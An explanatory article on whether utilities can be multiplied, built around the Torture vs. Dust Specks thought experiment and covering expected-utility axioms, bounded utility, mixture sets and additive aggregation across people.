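# Bounded and unbounded utility functions, and whether utilities can be multiplied like ordinary numbers

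## The dispute over dust specks and the terms it needs

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with larger numbers for better outcomes. To compare risky options, a chooser multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products. Writers on ethics often also multiply the badness of a harm to one person by the number of people who suffer it. A utility function is bounded if its values stay between fixed limits, and unbounded otherwise. Whether either kind of multiplication makes sense depends on the properties of the numbers, and much of the informal argument about this concerns one invented case.

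### One torture or a very large number of specks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posed the case on 30 October 2007 in a blog post, *Torture vs. Dust Specks*. Readers of LessWrong, a discussion site for such questions, later took it up again under the title *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks*. The choice is between one person being tortured for fifty years, without hope or rest, and 3^^^3 people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. Yudkowsky suggests the speck as "the least bad, bad thing that can happen", because it irritates the eye for a fraction of a second and is barely noticeable before a blink clears it. Neither outcome will happen to the person choosing. Yudkowsky wrote that he thought the answer was obvious, but did not say what it was, so as not to prejudice the replies.

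The number 3^^^3 is written in the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, with carets standing for upward arrows. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, which makes 3^^^3 equal to 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A tower of only four threes is far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, though Yudkowsky reckons one could still write out its value on 100 square kilometres of paper.

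Graham's number, which also comes up in the dispute, is even larger than 3^^^3. The mathematician Ronald Graham used it as an upper bound in a combinatorics problem. It is the last term in a sequence that runs from g1 to g64. The first term, g1, is 3^^^^3, with four arrows, and is already far larger than 3^^^3. Each later term is two threes with the previous term's number of arrows between them, so g2 has g1 arrows and g3 has g2 arrows.

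Yudkowsky later gave his own answer, torture. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky (2008) lists several principles and says which he accepts. One is that a 50% probability of something bad should weigh exactly half as much as the bad thing itself. Another is that two independent occurrences of a harm, to different people who do not interact, are exactly twice as bad as one. He puts both under the slogan "shut up and multiply", although the first is about probability and the second about the number of people harmed, and a person could accept either without the other. In the comments he ruled out side effects by stipulating that the specks cause no car crashes and the torture has no lasting consequences larger than a moderately sized galaxy. He wrote that he had picked 3^^^3 to make the arithmetic unnecessary, since "there are no natural utility differences that large."

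Some readers did the arithmetic anyway. In *How bad is the torture option?*, a comment on the original post, one reader takes the phrase about the least bad thing literally and treats the speck as the smallest discomfort a brain can register, one "dol". Assuming ten perceptions a second and twenty degrees of discomfort, each twice as bad as the one below, the commenter calculates that the torture consists of about 1.5 billion moments at 2^19 dols each. Both figures are wrong, because fifty years contain about 1.6 billion seconds, and so nearly 16 billion perceptions, and only eighteen doublings separate the speck from the top of the scale. With either the original or the corrected figures, the torture totals less than 10^16 dols, while the specks total 3^^^3. The commenter grants that three dols at once might be worse than one dol three times, but finds that hard to justify.

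*Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends the same verdict and notes how often the example comes up in discussions of the alleged vices of utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total well-being.

### The comment about Graham's number

A later commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post refused to multiply and gave three reasons. First, the speck's disutility (roughly, its badness as a number) could simply be 1 over Graham's number. Second, a utility function doesn't have to make sense for 3^^^^3 people, because it is meant for use in this world, where that many people are physically impossible. (The comment has four arrows where the original case has three.) Third, if some action has a minimal disutility, as Yudkowsky seemed to say, then utilities have a very different structure from the real numbers, and we can't assume that we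 can "multiply" them in the usual sense.

If fifty years of torture counts as 1 and a speck as 1 over Graham's number, then 3^^^3 specks add up to 3^^^3 divided by Graham's number, which is almost zero. So the proposal gives the answer its author wanted in the case as posed. But the specks still add up, and with enough people they would outweigh the torture. Elsewhere in the comments on *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, a participant who opposed the torture raised the number of people to Graham's number, but to ask whether anyone would personally pick up the blowtorch to spare that many people a speck.

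The reply to the proposed fraction was that if one air molecule hitting the eye had a disutility of 1 over Graham's number, then enough air pressure to kill a person would also have a negligible disutility, because the number of molecules involved is tiny beside Graham's number. The first commenter accepted this as a good argument against adding up such impacts linearly, and added that a day's worth of air molecules is good for someone who has to breathe, so there may be no such thing as *the* disutility of being bumped by a given kind of particle. In the air example, all the molecules strike one body and together do damage that none does alone, whereas the specks land in different eyes and Yudkowsky's stipulations keep them from combining into anything else.

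Discussing impossible numbers of people, the respondent asked whether a utility function that stops tracking utility at extreme values is only an approximation to a utility function. The respondent allowed that a model need not work at the extremes, but said that working there is evidence of its accuracy. The commenter was happy to call it an approximation, since a human brain modelling itself expects to affect a few billion people at most and needs only a few significant figures. The commenter added that a model that implies someone should be tortured to prevent blinks is failing at the extremes, and that this should count against it. A participant in the discussion under *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks* reached a similar view for a different reason. This participant would correct factual beliefs for the mind's poor grasp of huge numbers, but would not correct moral judgments, having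 a picture of an ideally rational agent but not of an ideally moral one.

The respondent gave the claim about a minimum the shortest answer, writing that Yudkowsky's point did not seem to depend on there being a least disutility, so there was no need to suppose that multiplication failed. The original post's wording allows both readings. Yudkowsky introduces the speck as the least bad thing that is still bad, but his question requires only a small harm and a great many people. Others in these threads treated the speck as replaceable. One thought a smaller harm was possible, such as a letter on a book's spine in a slightly less well-chosen font. Another told anyone who doubted that specks were bad at all to use a stubbed toe. The exchange did not pursue whether a minimum would in fact prevent multiplication.

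The commenter also tentatively suggested that a speck's disutility might vanish once the speck is gone and forgotten, while the torture's would not. The commenter's second suggestion was that the difference between a life with n specks and one with n + 1 is not worth considering when n is already large. For an immortal, n could be infinite and the difference exactly zero. The respondent objected that measuring a harm against a whole lifetime would give five seconds of pain more weight for a twenty-year-old who will die at 40 than for one who will live to 120.

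### Outcomes, prospects and utilities

Both sides used "utility" without saying what the numbers measure. An outcome is a complete way things could turn out, with nothing left to chance. If the rest of the world is held fixed, "One person suffers fifty years of torture and nobody gets a speck" describes one outcome, and "3^^^3 people get a speck each and nobody suffers torture" describes another. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes. Writers also call it a lottery or a gamble, even when no money is at stake.

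A utility function assigns a number $u(x)$ to each outcome $x$ in such a way that probability-weighted averages of the numbers rank the prospects. This average is the prospect's expected utility. If a prospect gives outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its expected utility is

$$p_1u(x_1) + p_2u(x_2) + \dots + p_nu(x_n).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary day has utility 0, a day with a headache −10, and a day with a broken arm −400. A 2% chance of the broken arm and a 98% chance of the ordinary day have an expected utility of 0.02 × (−400) + 0.98 × 0 = −8, while a certain headache has −10. Someone with this utility function therefore prefers the small risk of a broken arm to the certain headache. The calculation multiplies utilities by probabilities, but it doesn't show how bad two headaches would be, or headaches for two people, because those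 are further outcomes whose utilities would have to be given separately.

The zero and the unit of a utility scale can be chosen freely. *Pinpointing Utility*, a LessWrong post, uses "a normal day" as the zero and tasty sandwiches as the unit, and notes that very different choices would work as well. So a utility of 0 does not mean that a person feels nothing, nor does a negative utility mean that they are suffering. For the same reason, "1 over Graham's number" has no meaning without a unit, which is why the arithmetic above set the torture at 1.

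Disutility is the amount by which an outcome's utility falls below that of a stated baseline. The broken arm has a disutility of 400 if the baseline is the ordinary day, and 390 if it is the headache day. An increment is the change in utility from adding one more harm to those already present. The thousandth speck could add as much disutility as the first, or less, or more.

A utility function is bounded when all its values lie between two fixed real numbers, and unbounded otherwise. It can also have a limit on one side only, for example if things could get better without end but never worse than some level. The specks dispute concerns a limit on how bad outcomes can be, or equivalently an upper limit on disutility. No outcome has to reach this limit. If n specks had a total disutility of $1 - 1/2^n$, the totals would be 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, always rising but always below 1.

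### Smallest, largest, infinitesimal and infinite

People arguing about the specks slide between four ideas about size, and the commenter's three claims draw on more than one of them.

A smallest harm is the least amount of badness greater than zero. If harms come only in whole units, as in the comment about dols, the smallest harm is one unit. Otherwise, the answer may depend on whether we compare outcomes, prospects or increments. A single speck might be the least bad of all bad outcomes, yet a one-in-a-million chance of a speck is a prospect with a million times less expected disutility. The smallest increment may be different again, since an extra speck can add less harm than the first. The commenter wrote of an *action* with minimal disutility, and because actions usually lead to prospects, it is unclear which minimum was meant. Treating the speck as no harm changes the case, because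 Yudkowsky stipulated something bad. Several early respondents did this when they said that for them the speck rounds down to nothing, in which case 3^^^3 specks also come to nothing.

Total harm can have an upper limit whether or not there is a smallest harm. Whole-number disutilities have a smallest positive value but no largest one. The total harm from the halving specks never reaches 1, but there is no smallest increment because the increments shrink towards zero. A scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10 has both a smallest harm and a largest total, and the non-negative real numbers have neither.

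An infinitesimal harm is greater than zero but smaller than every fraction 1/n of some ordinary harm, however large the whole number n. No finite number of infinitesimal harms therefore adds up to the ordinary one. The real numbers contain no nonzero infinitesimals, so using them requires a larger number system. One over Graham's number is an ordinary positive fraction, not an infinitesimal, because Graham's number of them add up to exactly 1. An infinitesimal harm is also not the smallest possible harm, at least in number systems that allow division, because half of it is smaller still.

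An infinitely bad harm is worse than any finite number of the harms it is compared with. Calling torture infinitely bad can mean just that a speck is infinitesimal compared with it. Some people in the threads also proposed giving torture a utility of minus infinity. Others quickly objected that any action with any chance of leading to torture would then have infinite disutility, and that one second of torture would be exactly as bad as fifty years. Yudkowsky's own premise was that fifty years of torture is terrible but only finitely bad.

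## What expected utility multiplies

The utilities of the headache and the broken arm, −10 and −400, were invented. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get such numbers from a person's preferences between prospects, if those preferences satisfy four axioms. Their method also determines which calculations with the numbers make sense. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, recalls that other scholars widely misunderstood the theory at first, and that it took about a decade to correct the misunderstandings.

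### The four axioms

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a modern statement of the axioms. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be any prospects. The mixture $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)q$ gives $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and $q$ otherwise.

1. Completeness: of any two prospects, the chooser finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ is at least as good as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
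3. Independence: for any $\alpha$ below 1, $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)q$ is at least as good as $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)r$ exactly when $q$ is at least as good as $r$.
4. Continuity: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ is at least as good as $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

Suppose a biased coin determines the result of each option. If heads leads to the same result whichever option the chooser takes, independence requires the chooser to consider only the results on tails. Shakerinava and colleagues compare this to cancellation in algebra, where one strikes out a term that appears on both sides. The axiom is plausible because the coin can't land both ways, so a broken arm on heads can't make a headache on tails any worse.

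Fishburn uses a different form of continuity, due to Jensen. If $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$, and another is worse than $q$. Suppose $p$ is an uneventful day, $q$ is a speck in the eye and $r$ is fifty years of torture. Continuity then requires the chooser to prefer a small enough chance of torture, with an uneventful day otherwise, to a certain speck. Someone who would accept the speck to avoid any chance of torture, however small, violates the axiom. Fishburn sees some common sense in continuity but considers it mainly "a concession to our system of real numbers", because without it there may be no way to rank the prospects by giving each one a real number.

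### Building the numbers

We assign utility 1 to the ordinary day, the better of two reference outcomes, and utility 0 to the broken arm, the worse. To measure the headache, we ask the chooser to compare it with mixtures of these two. She would rather have the headache than a mixture with a 50% chance of the broken arm, but she would accept a one-in-a-million chance of the broken arm to avoid the headache. By continuity, some mixture in between is exactly as good as the headache. If that mixture has a 97.5% chance of the ordinary day and a 2.5% chance of the broken arm, the headache's utility is 0.975.

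Only one mixture can fit, because raising the chance of the better outcome always improves the prospect. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, derives this from independence. For example, a 98% chance of the ordinary day is the same as a 20% chance of the ordinary day and an 80% chance of the 97.5% mixture, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 0.98. The ordinary day is better than the 97.5% mixture, so replacing a 20% chance of that mixture with a 20% chance of the ordinary day is an improvement.

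Now take a prospect with a 70% chance of the ordinary day, a 20% chance of the headache and a 10% chance of the broken arm. Independence lets us replace the headache with the mixture that is exactly as good. The total chance of the ordinary day becomes

$$0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.975 = 0.895,$$

and the broken arm takes the remaining 0.105. The prospect's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.975 + 0.1 × 0, which is the same sum. Wei makes this replacement for one outcome after another, until every prospect with finitely many outcomes has become a mixture of the two reference outcomes. The better of two prospects is then the one that gives the better reference outcome a higher chance.

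Multiplying a utility by a probability makes sense because, on this scale, the utility is itself a probability. When the mixture replaces the headache in the prospect, 0.2 × 0.975 is the chance of drawing the mixture and then drawing the ordinary day from it.

Wei's proof covers a finite list of outcomes, which must have a best and a worst. Fishburn's proof doesn't need either, because it can measure an outcome beyond the two reference points by comparing one of them with a gamble between the other and that outcome. Suppose the chooser finds a broken arm exactly as good as a 90% chance of the ordinary day and a 10% chance of losing a leg. The broken arm has utility 0 and the ordinary day has utility 1, so 0 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × $u$, and losing a leg has utility −9.

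The same procedure gives a definite meaning to the proposal that a speck's disutility is 1 over Graham's number. If an uneventful life has utility 0 and fifty years of torture has utility −1, the proposal means that a speck for certain is exactly as bad as a one in Graham's number chance of torture. The chooser would therefore accept a speck to escape any larger chance of torture. Finding the utility of 3^^^3 specks would take a separate comparison with mixtures.

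Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities measure which risks a person would take, which may not match how strongly the person feels about the outcomes. Fishburn contrasts their theory with the older approach of the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. In Bernoulli's approach, a sum of money is halfway in utility between \$0 and \$100 if the person prefers \$100 to it as strongly as they prefer it to \$0. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, it is halfway if the person finds it exactly as good as a coin toss between \$0 and \$100. Someone who dislikes gambling might put the halfway sum at \$45 under Bernoulli's definition and \$35 under von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Fishburn reports that several writers wished von Neumann and Morgenstern had chosen a word other than "utility".

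### What survives a change of scale

The choice of 1 and 0 for the reference outcomes was arbitrary. Suppose another function $v$ also ranks prospects correctly by its probability-weighted averages. Write $x^+$ for the better reference outcome and $x^-$ for the worse. Any outcome $x$ is exactly as good as the mixture that gives $x^+$ with probability $u(x)$ and $x^-$ otherwise, so $v$ must give the two the same value:

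$$v(x) = u(x)\,v(x^+) + (1-u(x))\,v(x^-).$$

Wei rearranges this as $v(x) = a\,u(x) + b$, where $a = v(x^+) - v(x^-)$ is positive and $b = v(x^-)$. The numbers we choose for the two reference outcomes determine all the others. If the ordinary day gets 0 and the broken arm gets −400, then $a$ is 400 and $b$ is −400. The headache gets 400 × 0.975 − 400 = −10, as in the earlier example, and losing a leg gets −4,000.

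Other changes to the numbers may keep the outcomes in order but change the ranking of prospects. Taking square roots leaves the ordinary day at 1 and the broken arm at 0 but moves the headache from 0.975 to about 0.987. The headache would then rank above a gamble with a 98% chance of the ordinary day and a 2% chance of the broken arm, although this chooser prefers the gamble.

Temperature scales have the same freedom. In Celsius, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios of utilities are just as unstable, but ratios of utility differences are not. The gap between the ordinary day and the broken arm is 400, the gap between the ordinary day and the headache is 10, and the ratio is 40. Doubling every utility and adding 1,000 turns 0, −10 and −400 into 1,000, 980 and 200. The gaps are now 800 and 20, and the ratio is still 40. In general,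 for any outcomes $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$ where $z$ and $w$ differ in utility,

$$\frac{(a\,u(x)+b)-(a\,u(y)+b)}{(a\,u(z)+b)-(a\,u(w)+b)} = \frac{u(x)-u(y)}{u(z)-u(w)},$$

because $b$ drops out in the subtractions and $a$ in the division. This ratio also has a meaning in terms of choices. One fortieth is 2.5%, the chance of a broken arm that is exactly as bad as a certain headache. So "forty times as bad" makes sense as long as the speaker has a baseline in mind.

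### Three operations called multiplication

The same commenter's doubt about whether we can "multiply" utilities could be about at least three operations: multiplying a utility by a probability, a harm by the number of times it occurs, or one utility by another.

The axioms support the use of probabilities as multipliers, but strictly speaking what they support is a weighted average. If the probabilities $p_i$ add up to 1, then

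$$\sum_i p_i\,(a\,u(x_i)+b) = a\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) + b,$$

so changing the scale moves every prospect's expected utility in the same way and leaves the ranking alone. If the weights added up to 2 for one prospect and 1 for another, the first would gain $2b$ and the second only $b$, and a large enough $b$ could reverse their order. This is why multiplication by a probability has to apply to a difference from some baseline. A 50% chance of a harm, with the baseline otherwise, has a utility exactly halfway between the two, and therefore half the harm's disutility. Yudkowsky's principle that a 50% probability of a harm should weigh half as much as the harm is thus true by construction for anyone who satisfies the four axioms, provided that "weigh" refers to this kind of utility.

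His other principle, that two separate harms are exactly twice as bad as one, doesn't follow from the axioms. Suppose the total disutility of $n$ specks is $n$ for one person, $1 - 1/2^n$ for a second, and $n^2$ for a third. Each is offered a choice between one speck for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of two specks and a 50% chance of none.

| Disutility of $n$ specks | One speck for certain | 50% chance of two specks | Choice |
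|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 1 | 1 | indifferent |
| $1 - 1/2^n$ | 0.5 | 0.375 | the chance of two |
| $n^2$ | 1 | 2 | the certain speck |

All three satisfy every axiom, but only the first makes $n$ harms $n$ times as bad as one. The possible outcomes of a prospect exclude one another, so they cannot interact, whereas harms that we count together all happen, and the first may change how much the second matters. Multiplying by the number of harms therefore requires the further assumption that each harm adds the same amount of badness. When the harms fall on different people, this is an assumption about how to add harms across people.

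Multiplying one utility by another is different, because the order of the products can depend on where we put the zeros. Suppose Ann and Bob get utilities 1 and 4 from one plan, and 2 and 2.5 from another. The products are 4 and 5, which favours the second plan. Adding 10 to every utility leaves Ann's and Bob's preferences unchanged, but the products become 11 × 14 = 154 and 12 × 12.5 = 150, which favours the first plan. Until something fixes the zeros, a comparison of products has no meaning. The averages stay in the same order, at 2.5 and 2.25 before the change and 12.5 and 12.25 after it.

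Sometimes the situation itself provides a zero. In the theory of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, two people must agree on a plan, and if they fail each receives a known fallback, the disagreement point. Nash's solution picks the plan with the largest product of gains over that point,

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two people's utilities from the plan and $d_1$ and $d_2$ their utilities from disagreement. If disagreement gives Ann and Bob 0 each, the products are 4 and 5 as before. When we add 10 to every utility, the disagreement utilities also rise to 10, the gains are unchanged, and the products are still 4 and 5. Changing the unit of Ann's scale multiplies both products by the same positive factor and so doesn't affect the choice. What the Nash product multiplies, then, is two differences. It is a rule for bargaining, and evaluating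 a prospect by its expected utility never requires anything like it.

### Averages, groups, vector spaces and fields

An operation on numerical labels is meaningful only if it corresponds to something in the things labelled. House numbers are whole numbers, for example, but we learn nothing by adding them. Similarly, utilities are real numbers, and we can multiply any two real numbers, but it doesn't follow that we can meaningfully multiply two utilities. Mathematicians classify sets by the operations defined on them, and four of these classes matter here.

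| Structure | Operations | Example | What can take us outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture set | averaging two elements, with a probability as the weight | the numbers from −1 to 0 | doubling −0.75 |
| Ordered group | adding, subtracting and comparing, and so taking whole-number multiples | the whole numbers, positive and negative | halving 1 |
| Ordered vector space | adding, subtracting and comparing, and multiplying by any real number | differences in temperature | multiplying one temperature difference by another |
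| Ordered field | adding, subtracting and comparing, and multiplying or dividing any two elements, except dividing by zero | the fractions | multiplying by an irrational probability such as $1/\sqrt{2}$ |

The specks dispute involves multiplying a harm by a probability and by a number of people, and a set of utilities can allow one without the other. If utilities must lie between −1 and 0, any average of them stays in that range, but enough copies of any negative utility add up to less than −1. If utilities must be whole numbers, seven harms of size 1 add up to 7, but a 50% chance of one such harm would need the value 0.5, which isn't a whole number.

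The rational numbers form a field, so we can multiply any two of them, but averaging them with an irrational probability can give an irrational number. So being able to multiply utilities together doesn't guarantee that we can take the averages that expected utility uses. The real numbers are both a field and a vector space, which makes it easy to confuse the two structures.

The mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor worked out in 1953 how little structure the theorem needs. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, explains that they wanted a version of it that made no topological assumptions about lotteries, meaning no prior notion of which lotteries are close to each other. They started from mixture sets, whose rules Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, sets out. Write $x\lambda y$ for the mixture that gives $x$ the weight $\lambda$ and $y$ the rest. Then

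$$x1y = x, \qquad x\lambda y = y(1-\lambda)x, \qquad (x\lambda y)\mu y = x(\lambda\mu)y.$$

In words, a mixture that is all $x$ is $x$. The order of the ingredients doesn't matter. If we mix $x$ and $y$ half and half, then mix the result half and half with more $y$, we get a quarter $x$ and three quarters $y$. The only multiplication in these rules is $\lambda\mu$, one probability times another.

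These rules can fail for other kinds of mixtures. Mongin repeats a chemistry example in which two different gasolines, each with an octane number of 100, blend into one with a number of 105. Both gasolines are present in the blend and can react with each other, unlike the alternative outcomes of a lottery.

*The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) contains a general form of the theorem for mixture sets. A preference has a utility function that respects averages exactly when the preference is complete, transitive and independent and satisfies any one of three versions of continuity. The elements of the set need not be numbers, vectors or anything else that can be added.

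Mongin uses a set of three elements, $x$, $y$ and $z$, to show how weak the mixture rules are. Every mixture of two different elements in this set, in any proportion short of all or nothing, is $x$. In a vector space, changing the proportions of two different points gives a different result, so no line or region there behaves like this. The theorem applies even to mixture sets that don't fit into a vector space. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) gives an example of such a set with a preference that meets all of Herstein and Milnor's conditions. Once we group the elements that the chooser finds equally good, the groups line up like an interval of real numbers.

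Under the bare mixture rules, two lotteries with the same chances of the same three prizes may count as different. For example, suppose a lottery gives a 1/4 chance of \$3 and a 3/4 chance of a second lottery, which pays \$1 with probability 1/3 and \$2 with probability 2/3. Exchanging the \$1 and the \$3 leaves the overall chances at 1/4 for \$1, 1/2 for \$2 and 1/4 for \$3, but the two versions count as different in Mongin's construction from two-prize lotteries. He sees no significant gain from such a weak system and recommends adding two rules. One makes the grouping of three ingredients irrelevant. The other lets us cancel a common ingredient, so that if mixing $x$ with $y$ gives the same result as mixing $x$ with $y'$ in the same proportion, $y$ and $y'$ are the same. With these rules, a mixture set is essentially a convex set, a part of a vector space that contains every average of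 its points.

Embedding prospects in a vector space lets us subtract one from another and scale the difference. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) uses such an embedding to turn questions about mixtures into questions about vectors. The order on the vectors must respect addition and multiplication by positive numbers, so that $v$ is at least as good as $v'$ exactly when $\lambda v + w$ is at least as good as $\lambda v' + w$, for every vector $w$ and every positive real number $\lambda$. Vectors are multiplied only by numbers, never by each other. Mongin remarks that only mixing is basic, and that the vector operations are added afterwards, somewhat artificially.

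Some theories do place utilities in a field. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, represent preferences in ordered fields larger than the real numbers, partly to allow for preferences that violate continuity. But they require little of the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ that ranks the gambles. Besides giving better gambles higher values and fixing the unit, it has to satisfy

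$$\mathbb{E}(rf + sg) = r\,\mathbb{E}(f) + s\,\mathbb{E}(g)$$

for gambles $f$ and $g$ and real numbers $r$ and $s$. The field contains products of two expectations, but this condition never uses them. Expected utility needs averages, and a field is more than it needs, even where a field is a convenient place to keep the values.

### From whole-number multiples to real multiples

In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) builds a space of utilities in two stages that separate multiplication by a count from multiplication by a real number. He starts from a set of alternatives and the chooser's preferences among them, with no lotteries. He then forms inventories, lists of alternatives with whole-number counts, such as two of alternative $a$ minus three of alternative $b$. The move from $a$ to $b$ is the inventory $[b] - [a]$. Aryal calls such moves increments. So far we have used that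 word only for the move from $n$ harms to $n + 1$, but his increments can lead from any alternative to any other.

The chooser's preferences determine which moves are improvements, and a sum of improvements is also an improvement. Aryal treats two inventories as equal if favourable moves lead from each to the other. The result is an ordered group, the ledger group, in which we can add moves, reverse them and repeat them a whole number of times. If there are finitely many alternatives, the group has the form of a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, and a typical move cannot be halved.

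The second stage uses a standard construction, the tensor product, to extend the group to a vector space over the real numbers. This adds fractional and irrational multiples of moves, such as Aryal's example of "2.5 units of improvement". Any two moves now have an average, with any probability as the weight. A utility function corresponds to a linear map from the space to the real numbers that never gives an improvement a negative value. The extension still provides no way to multiply one move by another.

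It doesn't tell us how to value risks either, because Aryal's chooser never compares prospects. The space now contains half of the move from $a$ to $b$, but it doesn't follow that a 50% chance of making the move is worth exactly that half. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, that claim rests on the axioms about prospects, especially independence.

The group's whole-number multiples need the same care. Suppose the alternatives are no specks, one speck and two specks, and the chooser always prefers fewer. The group contains twice the move from none to one, $2([1] - [0])$, and also the move from none to two, $[2] - [0]$. These are different elements, because the chooser's ranking doesn't determine how much disutility the second speck adds compared with the first. Utilities of 0, −1 and −1.5 fit the ranking, and so do 0, −1 and −5. The two moves have the same value only if the second speck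 adds exactly as much disutility as the first.

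## Adding the same harm across many people

Yudkowsky's choice of torture depends on how much disutility each extra speck adds. Take a world with neither specks nor torture as the baseline. His argument then has three premises:

1. One speck has a disutility $e$ greater than zero.
2. Each further speck, in another person's eye, adds the same amount $e$, whatever else happens.
3. The torture has a finite disutility $T$, a real number on the same scale as $e$.

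So $N$ specks have a disutility of $Ne$, which exceeds $T$ whenever $N$ is greater than $T/e$. On the corrected figures from the comment about dols, the torture is less than 10^16 times as bad as a speck, so specks in the eyes of 10^16 people would be worse than the torture.

The argument doesn't depend on whether there is a smallest possible harm. If something half as bad as a speck is possible, the same argument works for it with twice as many people. If nothing is less bad than a speck, $e$ is still positive, so $Ne$ still exceeds $T$ when $N$ is large enough. Giving the speck a badness of 1 over Graham's number is also consistent with all three premises, and only raises $T/e$, which $N$ must exceed.

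The third premise puts the speck and the torture on one real-number scale, so it relies on the Archimedean property of the real numbers, which means that enough copies of any positive amount exceed any other amount. If the harm of a speck were infinitesimal compared with that of the torture, no finite number of specks would add up to the torture.

People who say a speck counts for nothing reject the first premise. One participant in the original thread tested this view by asking whether they would pay a penny to prevent all the specks. Someone who would pay seems to think the specks are bad, although one person who agreed to pay was worried about side effects, which the case excludes.

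### People whom the choice does not affect

The usual defence of the second premise is separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice should make no difference to how we rank the options. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky argues that the value of saving a life here can't depend on how many people are alive on the other side of the universe, so saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one.

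Suppose instead that the first speck adds 0.5 and each further speck adds half as much as the one before, while an itch always adds 0.3. We have to give either Ann a speck or Bob an itch. If nobody else has a speck, Ann's speck is worse, because it adds 0.5 and the itch adds 0.3. If one stranger in another galaxy already has a speck, Ann's adds only 0.25, so the itch is worse, even though nothing has changed for Ann or Bob.

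*Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, a sequel to the essay by Bentham's Bulldog, makes this objection using larger harms. If each extra torture adds less badness than the one before, and the additions shrink towards zero, then enough torture far away would make the torture of many people on Earth barely bad at all. It could add less badness than a single speck would if no one had ever had another. Philosophers who study the value of populations object similarly to average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise average well-being. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies against the Sum of Averages* quotes Kalle Grill's statement of this "Egyptology" objection, which is that whether it is good for a new life to start would depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

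Separability in the ranking of outcomes doesn't quite establish the second premise. Let $S$ be the ordinary sum of everyone's harms, and suppose a chooser's disutility is $1 - 1/2^S$. Each extra speck adds less disutility than the last, yet she still ranks outcomes by $S$, so harms to unaffected strangers never change her ranking. But she also ranks enough specks as worse than the torture. The shrinking increments affect only her choices between risky prospects.

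Economists have theorems that derive a sum from principles like separability. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes one in a tradition that began with Gérard Debreu. If an overall preference satisfies six axioms, it ranks options by applying the same increasing function to each person's value and adding the results. The function may give extra weight to people who are badly off. But if everyone who gets a speck starts out equally well off, each speck still lowers the sum by the same amount, which is enough for the argument about specks.

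Some views that reject separability agree with the additive view in practice. Average utilitarianism does so in the specks case, because the same people exist whichever option we choose, and dividing both totals by the same number doesn't change which is larger. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that many non-additive views converge on additive ones when the background population unaffected by the choice is large enough. It argues that the real background population may be large enough for this to matter. This helps with ordinary choices, but 3^^^3 people would far outnumber any background population we have reason to believe in.

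One commenter objected to the second premise. He estimated that there are at most 10^(10^20) distinct human-like minds, so nearly all of the 3^^^3 people would be exact duplicates, and he thought duplicates shouldn't add to the total. But 10^(10^20) distinct people are still far more than the 10^16 the argument needs, unless the harm of a speck is extraordinarily small, such as 1 over Graham's number. Another participant replied that some physicists think the universe is so large that every possible brain state already occurs somewhere. In that case, if duplicates added nothing, hurting people would add nothing bad either.

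### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave an argument for adding that starts from risk. Two coin tosses show how it works. In the first, heads gives Ann a speck and tails gives Bob one. In the second, heads gives both of them a speck and tails gives neither one. Ann has a 50% chance of a speck either way, and so does Bob. If neither has a reason to prefer one toss to the other, it seems that the tosses are equally good overall. Writing $D$ for overall disutility, we get

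$$\tfrac12 D(\text{Ann}) + \tfrac12 D(\text{Bob}) = \tfrac12 D(\text{both}) + \tfrac12 D(\text{neither}).$$

Since $D(\text{neither})$ is 0, $D(\text{both}) = D(\text{Ann}) + D(\text{Bob})$. The same reasoning applies if any number of other people get specks however the coin lands. By contrast, someone who assigns $n$ specks a disutility of $1 - 1/2^n$ prefers the second toss, even though Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the two tosses.

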